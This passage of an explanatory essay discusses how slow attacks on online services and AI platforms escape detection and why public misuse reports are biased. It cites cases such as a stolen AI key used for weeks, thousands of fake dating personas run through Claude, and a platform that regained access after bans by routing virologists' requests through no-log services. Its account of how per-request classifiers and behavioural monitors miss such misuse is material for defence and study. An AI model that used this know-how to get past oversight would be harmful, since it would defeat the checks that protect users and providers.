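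Bursztein's description of Google's experience suggests a reason. When services limit how much each account can do, attackers buy more accounts on a busy black market. This can earn them much more than a slow attack would. The patient refund thief gets about $7,200 in 86 days. A thief who takes $100 an hour sets off an alarm after about 15 hours. If new accounts cost $5 and the shop can't link them, that thief can open another after each alarm and take about $206,000 in the same 86 days, spending less than $700 on accounts.

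Attackers have more reason to be patient when a history is hard to replace, as with an engine's sensors or an employee's login. A stolen key to an AI service is somewhat hard to replace. Criminals took one from a victim and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. If the key had a record of ordinary business use, the attacks should have looked like a sudden change. In its description of the theft, Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone made that comparison or what ended the misuse.

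Comparison with past behaviour would probably have been useless in the dating-app case. A China-based studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas, which chatted with at least 25,000 users over two weeks in April 2026. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed the deception. If the apps worked this way from the start, there was no honest period to compare with, just as there was none for the insider in SRI's slides. The useful evidence was in advertisements that promised users real people.

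### Which attacks become public

Published cases are a biased sample. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones for its 2026 misuse report and warns that they aren't typical. The 832 accounts were the ones with enough detail to analyse, and Anthropic sees only what happens on its own service. Email providers are more secretive. Francisco Jáñez-Martino, who studies spam detection at the University of León, told the Daily Dot that they hardly ever publish how their filters work, because that would help people get around them.

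Companies also have their own reasons to publish reports of attacks. Anthropic used its accusations of distillation to argue for US controls on chip exports. Its counts may still be right, but this political interest could help explain why so many public reports cover copied models and so few cover, for example, slow fraud against shops.

Even if companies published every attack they found, slow attacks would be underrepresented because they are harder to detect. Suppose there are 100 fast attacks and 100 slow ones, and monitors catch 90% of the fast ones but only 5% of the slow ones. Slow attacks would then make up about 5% of known cases, despite being half of all attacks. A perfectly covert attack never becomes a known case, so we would expect a lack of reports whether such attacks are rare or usually succeed.

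Careless attackers are also more likely to appear in reports. Google Threat Intelligence Group says it disrupted several state-linked groups by exploiting mistakes they made in hiding their operations. One of these groups had used Gemini several days a week and set off Gemini's safety systems.

Searches of old records have the opposite bias, because a long attack is more likely to overlap with the period searched. An attack that lasts 180 days is about seven times as likely to overlap with a 30-day period as one that lasts a day. Anthropic recently searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Even when an attack overlaps with the period searched, it is found only if the records exist and the searcher recognises the attack in them.

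In one of Anthropic's cases, a platform let virologists use Claude in countries where Anthropic offers no service. Anthropic could not search the platform's history because the platform sent their requests through a service that kept no data. The investigation began after a classifier that checks single requests blocked a request for help with research that could make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform, but the operator regained access within days, and the researchers continued to reach Claude through services that stored nothing.
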